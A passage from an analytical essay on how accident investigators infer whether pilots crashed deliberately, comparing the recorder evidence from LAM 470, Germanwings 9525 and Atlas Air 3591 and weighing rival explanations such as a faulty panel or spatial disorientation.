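The investigators inferred that someone had pressed the mode buttons. The autopilot had been taking its altitude guidance from the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. If that computer had failed, the autopilot would have reverted to a basic mode that holds a fixed flight-path angle, and it could not have kept following the route laterally. The FDR shows that it instead switched to flight level change mode and kept following the route, so the inference doesn't depend on a missing caution.

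The investigators had not been able to match the caution near 17,000 feet to any abnormal system behaviour by the time of the interim report. The caution cannot have caused the descent, since it came almost five minutes after the change of mode and two and a half minutes after the speed brakes opened. It followed the loss of bleed air by 35 seconds, so the two may be connected, but that is a guess.

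Elimination can show that someone moved a control but may reveal little about why, as the changes to the air supply illustrate. Bleed air is compressed air from the engines, and it feeds the packs that pressurise the cabin. When pack 2 stopped, the flow from pack 1 increased, and pack 2 was running again after 76 seconds. Both bleed supplies went off only three and a half minutes before impact, and SKYbrary's summary of the final report says the cabin was pressurised throughout. If the aim was to disable the people in the cabin by depriving them of air, this was an ineffective way to do it. The reason for the nine-second advance of the thrust levers is just as unclear. It could have been hesitation, a test, or an adjustment that he changed his mind about.

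### A target below ground, and speed brakes left open

A crew that loses cabin pressure has to get down fast, so it descends steeply at idle thrust, with the speed brakes open and the speed near the maximum. Such a descent is therefore not in itself a sign that a pilot wants to crash. In an emergency descent, the crew levels off at about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks, or higher if the terrain requires it. An innocent explanation of LAM 470 would have to be something like a captain who was alone and believed he had an emergency.

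The selected altitude is very hard to reconcile with that. Moores gives the elevation of the crash site as 3,600 feet. The first setting, 4,288 feet, would have levelled the aircraft dangerously low, about 700 feet above the site. The second setting was some 1,700 feet below the surface, and the third, 592 feet, was about 3,000 feet below it. An autopilot descending to 592 feet there would fly the aircraft into the ground before levelling off.

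A mix-up with the approach to Luanda is a poor explanation for these settings, because the flight wasn't due to land for another two hours. Luanda is on the coast, so 1,900 feet would be an ordinary height on the approach there, but 600 feet would be very low. A slip of the fingers is no better as an explanation, since the pilot turned the knob three times, each time to a lower setting, and left the last one on the panel for more than nine minutes. It is hard to think of a confusion that would produce this more than very rarely, so the likelihood ratio must be high, although nobody can put a number on it.

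When the autopilot is holding a target speed, opening the speed brakes makes the aircraft descend more steeply, because they add drag and the autopilot lowers the nose to compensate. Forty seconds after the speed brake handle moved, the descent rate peaked at 10,560 feet a minute. A normal descent is around 2,000 to 2,500, according to Fear of Landing's *Mozambique (LAM) Flight 470* (2016).

The drag from the speed brakes also helped keep the autopilot's overspeed protection from interfering. Above the maximum operating speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that acts to reduce speed, which would have interrupted the dive. According to SKYbrary's summary, the speed brakes allowed a high descent rate without exceeding the limit. They only partly prevented the switch, as the interim report's timeline shows the autopilot entering its overspeed mode five times between 11:11:34 and 11:15:15.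 Moores quotes the investigators as calling the speed brakes "an indication of desire to achieve the highest rate of descent in autopilot mode".

That is a fair reading of what the pilot wanted from the aircraft, but a captain in a real emergency would want the same thing, so opening the speed brakes at 11:10:54 was weak evidence of intent. The evidence became much stronger when he left them open after the ground proximity alerts began, because a pilot who had misjudged his height would then need to climb, and open speed brakes make climbing harder. A pilot who had badly misjudged the elevation of the terrain might both set too low a target and hurry towards it, so the two signs overlap somewhat, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the case. That misjudgement cannot easily explain why he changed neither setting after the alerts.

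Moores also quotes the final report's conclusion that the inputs were "commanded rather than inadvertent", because they were logical responses to what the autopilot was doing, and that they showed "explicit knowledge" of the aircraft's systems. Nobody applied force to the control columns. This evidence rules out someone turning knobs at random or slumping against the controls. It is weaker evidence of intent, since a skilled pilot who believed he had an emergency would also have given the autopilot sensible commands.

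### The simulator replay

Test pilots from Embraer, the manufacturer, replayed the last 12 minutes in a Level D simulator, the highest grade, at a training centre in Brazil. Representatives of the Brazilian and Mozambican authorities were involved. The aims were to reproduce the accident sequence, compare the response to each input with the FDR data, and look for deficiencies in the aircraft's systems.

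The replay's "very close" match is good evidence that the commands were enough to produce the descent. If a hidden fault had been driving the real aircraft down, a simulator without that fault should have taken a different path. The interim report doesn't quantify "very close", and Embraer had an interest in clearing its aircraft, but the FDR showed no fault either.

The replay could establish almost nothing about the pilot, because the test pilots copied his inputs and the simulator would have followed the same path whatever his reasons. For Air France 447, the BEA had examined what the aircraft would have done without the pilot's inputs. Both exercises separate the pilot's contribution from the aircraft's, but neither can show what the pilot believed.

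In simulator tests, recovery was still possible after the first ground proximity alert, according to AeroInside's *LAM E190 over Botswana/Namibia on Nov 29th 2013, captain intentionally crashed aircraft* (2016). The test pilots knew what was coming and the captain may have reacted more slowly, so he had a chance to recover but might not have succeeded. The FDR shows no attempt. Unconsciousness does not easily explain this, because someone changed the target speed at 11:16:01, the same second as the first alert. If the captain collapsed, it would have to have been in the last 25 seconds, after more than nine minutes of well-ordered commands.

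### Banging, chimes and a locked door

The CVR recorded low and high chimes and repeated banging, which the interim report interprets as calls to enter the cockpit. According to AeroInside's extracts from the final report, it also recorded a sound like the door's unlocking jingle as the first officer left, followed by the electromechanical latch closing. Nobody in the cockpit spoke after the latch closed.

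The locked cockpit door is very weak evidence of intent, with a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it would have been locked on an ordinary flight too. Moores writes that the door locked electronically after the first officer went out, and The Namibian's *Mozambique plane crash was intentional report* says it locked automatically. LAM's manual, which *LAM Mozambique Airlines* quotes in translation, required the remaining pilot to lock the door and reopen it only for his returning colleague.

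The manual also required a cabin attendant to stay in the cockpit while a pilot was away. The investigators infer from the silence on the CVR that this rule was broken, and they list the breach as a contributing factor. The breach does not show that the captain was preparing for the descent, because the manual made the pilot who was leaving responsible for calling an attendant.

The captain did not let the first officer back in, and that counts against him. SKYbrary's summary uses stronger wording, that the captain "prevented him from re-entering". The interim report's timeline records no movement of a door switch, and the banging would sound the same whether the captain actively refused entry or ignored it. Since he was conscious and adjusting the speed, the difference may not matter much.

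It is less clear how many of the commands he gave while someone was trying to get in. The final report, as AeroInside quotes it, places the first attempt on the door about 1 hour 56 minutes 46 seconds "into the flight", shortly before the speed brakes opened. Fear of Landing places it four minutes earlier, during the altitude selections. The aircraft had already crashed by that long after take-off, so the quoted time is probably measured from the start of the voice recording, and any conversion to UTC is a guess. On either account, he opened the speed brakes after the first attempt, and the knocking grew louder as the descent went on. He continued despite the knocking, which is harder to mistake for a false alarm than a warning tone is.

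The radio record adds much less evidence. The captain made no distress call, which fits badly with an emergency descent. But he didn't ignore any calls either, because nobody called him during the descent. The controller in Botswana was covering two sectors and dealing with a false conflict alert, and first tried to reach the flight at 11:17:33, about a minute after the crash.

### "Believed to be the Captain"

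The final report by Namibia's Ministry of Works and Transport, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report ACCID/112913/1-12 (11/29/2013, Embraer 190, C9-EMC)* (2016), identifies both pilots only tentatively in its statement of probable cause. It refers to the man who went to the lavatory as "the person believed to be the co-pilot". The identification depends on sound. One man said he was leaving, the door opened and closed, and no later voice or struggle suggested that anyone else was in the cockpit. As Fear of Landing points out, this is an extrapolation, though a convincing one. News coverage tended to omit this uncertainty, and The Namibian's version of the probable-cause statement attributes the inputs to "the captain". The investigators recommended that ICAO look into cockpit video that would show who was at the controls and where their hands were.

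The investigators were less cautious about intent than about who made the inputs. Early in the inquiry, FlightGlobal reported, they said the actions showed "clear intent" for reasons that were "unknown". According to SKYbrary's summary of the final report, they concluded that all the evidence showed a clear intent to set up a high-speed collision with the ground. They never learned much more about the reasons.

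After reaching that conclusion, the investigators travelled to Mozambique and interviewed both pilots' families and friends. The captain had been separated from his first wife for almost ten years, but their divorce was not complete. A year before the crash, his son had died in a car accident that was a suspected suicide, and the captain reportedly did not attend the funeral. His youngest daughter had recently had heart surgery. The investigators thought such experiences could have affected his state of mind but could not establish a motive for suicide. Their caution seems right, because many pilots go through a separation or a child's illness and keep flying safely, and investigators who have already decided that a man crashed on purpose are likely to find something in his life that looks like a reason. The son's death is harder to discount, but it is still far from enough to establish a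 motive.

Other evidence about his state of mind is thin. FlightGlobal's article on the final report says a routine medical check three months before the crash included a psychological evaluation, but the investigators did not specify its psychological findings. They also requested his financial and insurance records, but legal and bureaucratic obstacles kept them from getting these before they finished. The toxicology is ambiguous. Fear of Landing reports that tests for drugs and alcohol found nothing, but AeroInside quotes the wording as "None was found given the degree of fragmentation and degradation", which may mean only that the remains were too badly damaged to test properly.

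## Germanwings 9525: altitude selections rehearsed on the previous flight

The FDR from Germanwings 9525 also held data from the previous flight, which the same two pilots had flown that morning, whereas the LAM 470 investigators had only one flight to interpret. On both Germanwings flights, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet, the lowest an A320 pilot can select, after the captain left the cockpit. The first flight landed normally in Barcelona, but the second hit a mountainside in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA attributes the crash to the "deliberate and planned action" of the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, and the case that he planned it depends heavily on the earlier flight.

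### Ten minutes from cruise to impact

The aircraft took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf at 9:00 UTC with the co-pilot as pilot flying, and levelled off at 38,000 feet at 9:27. At 9:30:00 the captain read back a routine clearance. Eight seconds later he said he was leaving the cockpit and asked the co-pilot to take over the radio. The table lists the recorded commands alongside the calls and sounds that reached the cockpit, all from the BEA's timeline.

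| Time | Commands and control inputs | Calls, sounds and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | | Cockpit door opens, then closes |
| 9:30:53 | Selected altitude goes from 38,000 to 100 ft in one second; open descent and idle thrust follow a second later | |
| 9:33:12 | Target speed switches from automatic to manual, then to 308 knots | |
| 9:33:35 | Target speed drops to 288 knots, then changes six times in 13 seconds, ending at 302 | |
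| 9:33:47 | | Controller calls, then twice more within 30 seconds |
| 9:34:23 | Target speed 323 knots | |
| 9:34:31 | | Door buzzer, for one second |
| 9:34:38 to 9:35:01 | | Three more radio calls |
| 9:35:03 | Target speed 350 knots, the maximum | |
| 9:35:04 to 9:39:27 | | Four interphone calls, six bouts of knocking, eight radio calls; a muffled voice asks for the door to be opened |
| 9:39:30 to 9:40:28 | Small inputs on the right sidestick, from 9:39:33 to 9:40:07 | Five violent blows on the door; a call from another aircraft |
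| 9:40:41 | | Ground proximity warning, until the end |
| 9:41:06 | | Impact |

On LAM 470, starting the descent took two commands on different controls, almost two minutes apart. On the A320 both steps use the same knob, and on Germanwings 9525 the whole sequence took about two seconds. A slip is therefore easier to imagine at 9:30:53 than on LAM 470.

The speed settings are much harder to explain as a slip. The target speed changed ten times in under two minutes. With the engines at idle, the autopilot can gain speed only by lowering the nose, so a higher target speed steepens the descent. Two of the increases came after the controller had started calling. The last came 32 seconds after the door buzzer and two seconds after the sixth radio call.

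The co-pilot is also unlikely to have misjudged his height. The crash site is 1,550 metres above sea level, so the selected altitude was about 5,000 feet below the ground there. It was mid-morning, the lowest cloud was above 15,000 feet, and visibility below it was more than 10 kilometres. Anyone looking out of the windows would have seen mountains for roughly the last three minutes.

### The flight to Barcelona

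On the earlier flight, the captain left the cockpit at 7:19:59, at 37,000 feet. Half a minute later, a controller in Bordeaux told the crew to descend to 35,000 feet, and the co-pilot read this back as the descent began. At 7:20:50, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, rose to the maximum of 49,000 feet, and returned to 35,000. The controller then cleared the flight down to 21,000 feet, and six seconds later the selected altitude was 21,000 feet.

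From 7:22:27 the selected altitude was 100 feet most of the time, with several changes, until it settled at 25,000 feet at 7:24:13. Two seconds later the captain asked to come in, and the door opened at 7:24:29. The Los Angeles Times' *Germanwings crash copilot tried descent on earlier flight, report says* (2015) reports five selections of 100 feet.

None of these altitude selections changed the aircraft's path, because the autopilot was already in a normal descent, according to the presentation slides in the BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016). Changing the selected altitude from 21,000 feet to 100 feet would have had an effect only when the aircraft reached 21,000 feet, where it would otherwise have levelled off, and the co-pilot had removed the 100-foot selection before then. Had he left it in place, the autopilot would presumably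 have continued descending.

The BEA says only that the co-pilot's altitude selections on the previous flight "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". The data would look much the same if he had begun an attempt and abandoned it, and nothing on the recorders distinguishes the two. A rehearsal could have shown him how quickly the knob turned and whether anyone would notice, but not how the aircraft would leave level cruise. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude to the ground, but in March 2015 French controllers' screens did not display it.

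The three-second selection at 7:20:50 is weak evidence by itself. The setting went to both ends of its range, which a bored pilot might do by spinning the knob. The later selections are much harder to dismiss:

- They continued for 1 minute 46 seconds, far longer than anyone should need to correct a slip.
- Nothing the controllers had asked for was anywhere near 100 feet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Germanwings crash co-pilot practiced slow descent before, report finds* calls repeated selections this low highly unusual when the instruction was for a gradual descent.
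- They fell within the four and a half minutes when the captain was out, and stopped just before he returned.
- About two hours later, the same figure appeared 29 seconds after the captain left again.

The co-pilot reset the selected altitude two seconds before the buzzer sounded, so he cannot have been reacting to it. He may have seen the captain coming on the cockpit screens that show the area outside the door, but that is a guess. The Los Angeles Times says he restored the correct altitude, but he left 25,000 feet on the panel, and the last instruction in the BEA's timeline was for 21,000 feet. The BEA does not explain the difference.

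It may be possible to measure how often innocent pilots select 100 feet at cruising height, which cannot be done for most signatures of intent. Airlines routinely analyse data from a quick access recorder, which on this aircraft stored the same parameters as the FDR, so an airline could count these selections. The BEA gives no such count. Even if the pattern is very rare, it could be a poor alarm before a crash, because pilots who intend to crash are rarer still and most alerts could be false. After a crash, the same pattern is strong evidence of intent because intent is much more likely to begin with.

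### How long was he conscious?

A pilot who does not answer the radio or open the door may be unconscious. Two days after the crash, the French prosecutor said that the CVR had picked up only breathing inside the cockpit until impact (Smith, 2015, *Germanwings co-pilot deliberately destroyed plane*). The breathing shows that the co-pilot was alive, but not that he was conscious.

The breathing rate is weak evidence and does not settle the matter either. In AeroInside's *Germanwings A320 near Barcelonnette on Mar 24th 2015*, Simon Hradecky, who runs the accident website The Aviation Herald, gives the rate as a regular 26 breaths a minute and reads it as a sign that the pilot was incapacitated within seconds of being left alone. But fear or agitation could also make a conscious man breathe fast.

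The speed settings are much better evidence that the pilot was awake. The target speed was switched to manual and then changed ten times, which he must have been awake to do, unless a fault caused the changes. But the last change was at 9:35:03, and no further control input appears for four and a half minutes.

That gap affects how much his silence proves. By 9:35:03 he had ignored six radio calls and one buzzer. The interphone calls, knocks, blows and ground warnings all came later, and treating his lack of response to them as refusal assumes that he was still conscious. If he fainted at 9:36, the crash would still not be an accident, because he had already commanded the descent, but his later silence would not be evidence against him.

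The sidestick inputs suggest, but do not prove, that the co-pilot was still conscious near the end. They came from his stick, on the right, lasted about half a minute, and were too small to disconnect the autopilot, so they had no effect on the flight path. The BEA's *Rapport préliminaire* (2015) describes them as nose-down, a detail missing from the final report. They began three seconds after the first violent blow on the door, so he may have flinched or tensed his arm. His body could also have moved the stick if he had slumped against it. The BEA draws no conclusion about what he was trying to do.

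The BEA suggests that the co-pilot may have failed to respond to calls and knocks because of "cognitive constriction", a narrowing of thought, similar to tunnel vision, that the psychologist Edwin Shneidman described in suicidal people. The BEA had made a similar suggestion about Air France 447, where a heavy workload may have kept the pilots from registering the stall warning. If narrowed attention can explain silence in both deliberate and confused pilots, silence alone does not distinguish them very well.

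### Locked, or just not opened

Regulators required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to keep intruders out. On this A320 the door locked electrically each time it closed. A person in the cabin could ask to enter by typing one of two codes on a keypad:

- The **normal code** sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. A pilot can then look at the camera picture and unlock the door with a switch. If nobody touches the switch, the door stays locked.
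- The **emergency code** is for situations such as a pilot who may have passed out. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, and if nobody touches the switch in that time, the door unlocks for five seconds.

The switch also has a LOCK position, which keeps the door locked and disables the keypad for five minutes. A pilot can keep out someone who uses the normal code by doing nothing, but must select LOCK to keep out someone who uses the emergency code.

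The CVR recorded one buzzer during the descent, at 9:34:31. It lasted 980 milliseconds, like the routine requests earlier in the recording, and the BEA thinks it extremely unlikely that this was an emergency request cut short by the switch. The CVR did not record a 15-second emergency buzzer. Perhaps nobody entered the emergency code, or the keypad did not accept it, either because the co-pilot had selected LOCK or because of a fault. The BEA writes that he "kept the cockpit door locked". He did not open it, but no recording shows that he touched the switch.

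To find the sound of the switch on the CVR, the BEA flew a similar Germanwings A320 near Hamburg on 12 May 2015, operated the cockpit controls and added more than 50 sounds to its audio library. The accident recording contained over a hundred noises after the captain left, most of them too faint to identify. The switch was sometimes audible in the tests, but its sound varied with how the pilot released it, so the investigators had no consistent sound to search for. The origin of a loud clack near the end of the buzzer remains unknown. It was a candidate for the switch, but it was louder than the switch, did not cut the buzzer short and matched nothing in the library.

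The co-pilot probably did not lock the captain out in advance, so the lock switch is not evidence of a preparatory act. The BEA does not make this inference, but it follows from the timing. Selecting LOCK disables the keypad for five minutes, and the buzzer sounded 4 minutes 7 seconds after the captain left. If the co-pilot had selected LOCK in that time and not cancelled it, the keypad would still have been disabled and the buzzer should not have sounded. If he selected LOCK immediately after the buzzer, it would have expired about a minute and a half before impact unless he renewed it.

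### What the medical history adds

The BEA used the co-pilot's medical history mainly to explain how he came to be flying that day. He had a severe depressive episode with suicidal thoughts in 2008 and 2009. He recovered, and flew on a medical certificate that would become invalid if he relapsed. From December 2014 he saw several doctors about his sleep and vision, and eye specialists found no physical cause for the vision problems. On 10 March 2015 a doctor referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment for a possible psychosis. Two days later the doctor signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash, but Germanwings never received the sick note.

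The co-pilot's relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed, and the BEA's experts could not reach an unambiguous diagnosis. Most of them thought the limited information might fit a psychotic depressive episode. This somewhat raises the prior probability of a deliberate act, but it does little to distinguish deliberate inputs from confused ones, because a psychotic pilot might also be badly confused. The altitude and speed commands are the main evidence that his inputs were deliberate, and they would be nearly as strong without any medical evidence.

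### A wrong answer from the descent path

On 26 March 2015, while the flight data recorder was still missing, Dieter Scholz, a professor of aircraft design in Hamburg, posted an engineering note on figshare, an open research repository. In *Analyzing the Descending Flight of the Germanwings A320 4U9525 on 2015-03-24*, he tried to work out what had happened on board using only the aircraft's path.

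As Scholz explains, his data came from public sources, chiefly the tracking site Flightradar24. It gave the time, altitude, ground speed and vertical speed. He combined these with basic performance calculations and his knowledge of the A320's systems, and arrived at the following sequence:

1. Something unknown started the descent.
2. At Mach 0.82, the aircraft's high-speed protection disconnected the autopilot.
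3. The aircraft then descended at idle thrust under its normal flight-control laws, with the pilots probably touching neither the sidesticks nor the thrust levers.

He concluded that no pilot intervention was needed to explain the last nine minutes.

Search teams found the FDR a week later, on 2 April. It showed that the autopilot had stayed engaged to the end, so the second step was wrong. The third step was nearly right about the sidesticks and right about idle thrust, but neither meant that the pilot was inactive, because he was giving his commands through the autopilot panel.

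The note's reasoning would have been weak even if the autopilot had disconnected. An idle descent can follow much the same path whether or not a pilot commanded it, so the path has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the probability that a pilot was involved. Fighter Sweep, an aviation blog, used similar public tracking data to infer a commanded descent with a target altitude below the mountain tops. That inference was correct, but the path supported it no better than it supported Scholz's version. The selected altitude, which the aircraft transmitted throughout, would have been far more informative.

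Scholz later argued from the flight path, on his website, that the speed brakes had not been out, which counts against a full emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure. When the BEA announced on 3 April that the pilot had repeatedly changed the autopilot setting to increase speed, Scholz replied that an aircraft's calibrated airspeed rises by itself as it descends. That could explain a change in the aircraft's speed, but not a change in its target speed, which the FDR records separately.

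HAW Hamburg's *Flugzeugbau-Studenten bilden sich eigene Meinung* (2015), published on 31 March, reasonably objected that nobody had given the co-pilot the presumption of innocence. The prosecutor had accused him on 26 March, before anyone had the FDR. Later data supported the accusation, but at the time it rested on much weaker evidence.

### Could the control panel have done it?

On the second anniversary of the crash, the co-pilot's father held a press conference to dispute the BEA's finding. The Aviation Herald took up his case, according to Fear of Landing's *Pilot Suicide Disputed by Family*. According to Wise (2017), in *Andreas Lubitz's Family Disputes Germanwings Suicide Scenario*, the family's side argued that there was no motive and questioned whether a browsing history about cockpit doors really came from the iPad in question. The BEA replied that the claims were incompatible with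 the recorded data. Neither the question of motive nor the source of the browsing history bears on the altitude and speed settings.

AVweb's *Reopening Of Germanwings Investigation Urged* reports that Hradecky called for a new investigation in March 2025. He had bought two A320 flight control units, the panels that hold the altitude and speed knobs, and says he made the selected altitude jump without touching the knobs. He theorizes that a faulty panel produced the 100-foot selections on both flights, and that the pilot alone in the cockpit was incapacitated during the second. He worked from French and German court files and did not have the recordings.

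The theory identifies a real gap in the evidence, because false selections generated by the panel might leave much the same trace in the FDR as a pilot turning the knob. The BEA found no relevant system fault in the data, but the tests it describes covered sounds and the door system, not the panel. Hradecky also says the CVR transcript records the sound of the altitude knob during the climb but not when the descent began. The missing sound is weaker evidence than it seems, because the BEA found most cockpit noises too faint to identify.

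Other parts of the record are hard to explain as a fault. On the first flight, which lasted nearly two hours, the captain was out of the cockpit for four and a half minutes. If he left only once, a fault equally likely to start at any moment had about a 4% chance of starting while he was out. On the second flight, after half an hour without trouble, it would have had to start within 29 seconds of his leaving. The speed changes, including six small adjustments in 13 seconds, look more like someone turning a knob than a panel jumping between values. A faulty panel also cannot move a sidestick or cause the noise, 70 seconds after the door closed, that the BEA identified as a pilot's seat moving.

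The crew's behaviour between the flights also counts against a fault. On an airline pilots' forum, CGLimits (2025) objects that a pilot whose altitude selector spun itself down would divert, or report it and refuse to fly until someone had fixed it. This crew messaged maintenance during the first flight because the front toilet was not flushing properly, and the captain telephoned about it from Barcelona, but the BEA mentions no report about the altitude selector.

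Hradecky argues that a person could not have made some of the jumps by hand, such as the one from 100 to 25,000 feet within a second and with no overshoot. He puts the odds of a person making all the recorded changes in step with the FDR's sampling at less than 1 in 370,400, and the probability of a fault at 99.999%. The second figure does not follow from the first, because it also depends on how likely a fault was to begin with and how likely it was to produce the rest of the record, including its timing. The one-second jump to 100 feet needed little precision, because the range ends at 100 and the selection could not overshoot. The jumps to 21,000 and 25,000 feet support his argument better, and the BEA does not discuss them.

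His claim that the keypad was defective has a more limited effect. If the emergency code did not work, that would explain the missing 15-second buzzer even if no one selected LOCK. This would weaken the inference that someone selected LOCK, but it would not affect the evidence from the descent commands.

Hradecky also argues that the captain, not the co-pilot, stayed in the cockpit. He says the man who announces he is leaving is heard on the audio channel for the right-hand seat, where the co-pilot sits, and that the French gendarmes assumed the stronger voice was the captain's. The sidestick inputs are evidence against this, because they came from the right-hand side, and a captain alone in the left seat would have had to reach across the cockpit to make them. Playing the recording to people who knew both men would be a more direct test, and Hradecky says investigators never did this. If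 he were right, the medical history would concern the wrong man, but the altitude and speed settings would still need an explanation.

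## Three flights that test the signatures: Atlas Air 3591, China Eastern 5735 and Air India 171

LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 crashed after steady descents, whereas the startled pilot of Air France 447 moved his sidestick from side to side almost to its stops. Three crashes are too few to support a rule that a steady descent into the ground suggests intent and erratic inputs suggest confusion. The autopilot also flew both of the steady descents, so their steadiness doesn't show how a pilot acting deliberately would handle the controls.

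Three other crashes show how such a rule can fail. On Atlas Air 3591 (2019), a disoriented pilot pushed a Boeing 767 into a dive and kept pushing. On China Eastern 5735 (2022), the control wheel of a Boeing 737 moved back and forth, perhaps because two people were fighting over it. On Air India 171 (2025), the main evidence is the recorded positions of two fuel switches, which cannot move smoothly or erratically. Investigators have published a final report only on Atlas Air 3591, and no official finding attributes intent to anyone on the other two flights.

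### Thirty-two seconds on Atlas Air 3591

Atlas Air 3591 was carrying cargo from Miami to Houston on 23 February 2019, with a captain, a first officer and a third pilot in the jump seat. The first officer was the pilot flying. The autopilot and autothrottle were engaged, and the aircraft was descending towards a selected altitude of 3,000 feet when its go-around mode came on. This mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing, adds thrust and raises the nose into a climb. The aircraft hit a marsh in Trinity Bay, Texas, 32 seconds after the mode came on, and all three pilots died. The times below come from the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020).

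| Time | What the FDR recorded | Speech and sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12:38:31 | Go-around mode comes on at about 6,300 ft; over the next six seconds thrust increases and pitch goes from 1° nose-down to 4° nose-up | A click |
| 12:38:36 | Speed brakes retract | |
| 12:38:38 | Nose begins to drop under manual inputs | |
| 12:38:40 | | Caution beeper |
| 12:38:42 | Forward acceleration peaks at 0.27 g | Captain is answering a controller |
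| 12:38:45 | Thrust levers move back, then forward again, within about three seconds | First officer: "whoa", then a remark about his speed |
| 12:38:46 to 12:38:56 | Left and right elevators take different positions; the dive steepens to about 49° nose-down | First officer: "we're stalling" |
| 12:38:56 | At about 3,000 ft, both elevators start moving nose-up | Captain: "what's goin' on?"; a siren begins |
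| 12:38:59 | Elevators are fully nose-up | Jump-seat pilot: "pull up" |
| 12:39:03 | Recording ends at 20° nose-down and more than 400 knots | |

The NTSB is confident that neither pilot wanted go-around mode, because the aircraft was 40 miles from the airport, where a pilot would have no reason to select it, and neither of them announced it. It is less certain how the mode came on. The switches for it are on the underside of the thrust levers. Atlas told the pilot flying to keep a hand on the speed brake lever during such a descent, which would have put the first officer's left wrist close to one of the switches. Light turbulence began six seconds before the mode came on. The NTSB thinks the turbulence moved his arm so that his wrist or watch touched the switch, but it could not establish which switch moved or whether he was wearing a watch. If the NTSB is right, this is a rare case of a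 pilot making an input without meaning to make one.

Overriding the autopilot took more than 25 pounds of force, so the push on the control column was not an accidental touch. The FDR recorded only the left column's position, and the first officer sat on the right. The NTSB attributes the first nose-down inputs to him because he was flying and had not handed over control, and the captain was busy on the radio.

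### Why he pushed

The NTSB concluded that the first officer probably felt the nose pitching up much more than it really was. The otoliths, tiny organs in the inner ear, respond to gravity and acceleration in the same way. When an aircraft speeds up, the combined force on a pilot points partly backwards, as it would if he tipped his head back. If he cannot see outside, he may feel that the nose is rising, an effect called the **somatogravic illusion**.

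A simplified formula gives the size of the false tilt:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)$$

Here *a* is the forward acceleration and *n* is the load pressing the pilot into his seat, both in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.27 g and normal weight, the tilt is about 15 degrees. Pushing the nose down makes a pilot lighter in his seat, so *n* falls and the tilt grows. At half his normal weight, the same acceleration would produce a tilt of about 28 degrees. The NTSB did a fuller calculation from the recorded data and found the same pattern. After the first officer pushed, the combined force swung sharply backwards, and he may even have felt that he was tumbling over backwards.

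Pushing forward on Atlas Air 3591 strengthened the sensation that had made the first officer push, whereas lowering the nose on Air France 447 could set off the stall warning and so discourage the correct input.

The NTSB had to infer the illusion from the circumstances. The first officer began pushing on the controls as the forward acceleration built up, when the aircraft was probably in cloud at the edge of a cold front. He said it was stalling, but it was flying faster than 250 knots and was nowhere near a stall. The elevators moved nose-up at about 3,000 feet, roughly where the aircraft came out of the cloud and the pilots could see which way it was pointing.

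The main rival explanation is a display fault. About two minutes before go-around mode came on, the first officer had a problem with his displays and handed control to the captain. He soon said that pressing a button had fixed it, and took control back. If the fault had returned, he might have been following a false display instead of a false sensation, but the NTSB found no sign that it had. The FDR could not confirm even the first fault, and the CVR is the only evidence that he pressed the button. The FDR recorded no change in the button's position, but it sampled the position only every four seconds, and in simulator trials a pilot could press and reset the button in less time than that.

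His belief that the aircraft was stalling does not explain the first push, because he mentioned a stall only about ten seconds later. It may explain why he kept pushing, since the remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. The NTSB thinks the sensations of pitching up and falling absorbed his attention and convinced him that the aircraft was stalling when it was not. The pilot of Air France 447, by contrast, pulled back while his aircraft was actually stalled.

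### A dive that could look deliberate

On its own, the pitch data from Atlas Air 3591 would fit a deliberate dive. The aircraft pitched down for about 18 seconds, during which someone overpowered the autopilot and a caution sounded. For the last ten of those seconds, the first officer was also pushing against the captain. At about the time he said "whoa", the first officer let the column return almost to neutral and then pushed it forward again. The NTSB suggests that he was testing how it felt to ease the pressure, or that it was a startle reflex, though an investigator looking for intent might see a renewed decision to dive.

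The NTSB lists seven other airliner crashes between 1994 and 2016 in which pilots experienced the somatogravic illusion. The crashes killed 529 people. Confused pilots therefore dive into the ground often enough that a steep dive in cloud, after a burst of thrust, has a fairly low likelihood ratio for deliberate over confused input. The ratio would be higher without the cloud or the acceleration, because the illusion depends on both. The illusion would do little to explain the Germanwings descent, which lasted about ten minutes in good visibility.

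But most pilots who trigger go-around mode by accident do not dive. A NASA database of voluntary safety reports contained 11 such events on other aircraft types between 1990 and 2017, and every crew recovered. The NTSB attributes the difference partly to the first officer's record. He had failed training at several airlines, and instructors said he became overwhelmed and acted impulsively when something unexpected happened. Hindsight may have influenced the instructors' descriptions, but the failed tests were on file before the crash. This record makes an extreme reaction from him more plausible, which further lowers the likelihood ratio.

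The first officer had left previous employers and training failures off his job applications, which the NTSB describes as "deliberate attempts to conceal" his record. It calls his response to the mode change "inappropriate". The difference suggests that the milder wording reflects what the NTSB believed about the dive, and not just a reluctance to discuss intent.

The final seven seconds are the best evidence that the first officer did not want to crash. Both elevators moved to the full nose-up position and stayed there. The NTSB thinks both pilots were probably pulling by then, which a pilot who wanted to hit the ground would not do. It acknowledges that one pilot pulling alone could have produced the same data. But the elevators had been at different angles while the two men disagreed, and they matched again when the aircraft left the cloud, as one would expect if the first officer had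 seen the ground.

### Opposed inputs with the same aim

On the 767, moving either control column normally moves both elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. If the pilots apply opposite forces and one of them uses about 70 pounds or more, an override mechanism separates the two sides, so each column moves only the elevator on its own side. From 12:38:46, the flight data showed the right elevator further nose-down than the left, which let the NTSB see that the captain was pulling back while the first officer pushed forward.

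Neither pilot announced that he had control. The captain should have said so when he began to pull, and the NTSB thinks his failure to take over allowed the first officer to keep steepening the dive. The captain had been setting up the approach and talking to air traffic control, so he became aware of the situation late and did not understand it. About ten seconds after he started pulling, he asked what was happening.

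Both pilots apparently wanted to save the aircraft, but they disagreed about what it was doing. Evidence of opposing control inputs is therefore not enough to show that one pilot wanted to crash. This matters for China Eastern 5735, where the evidence of opposing inputs is weaker and investigators have said much less about the pilots.

### China Eastern 5735: fuel off at 29,000 feet

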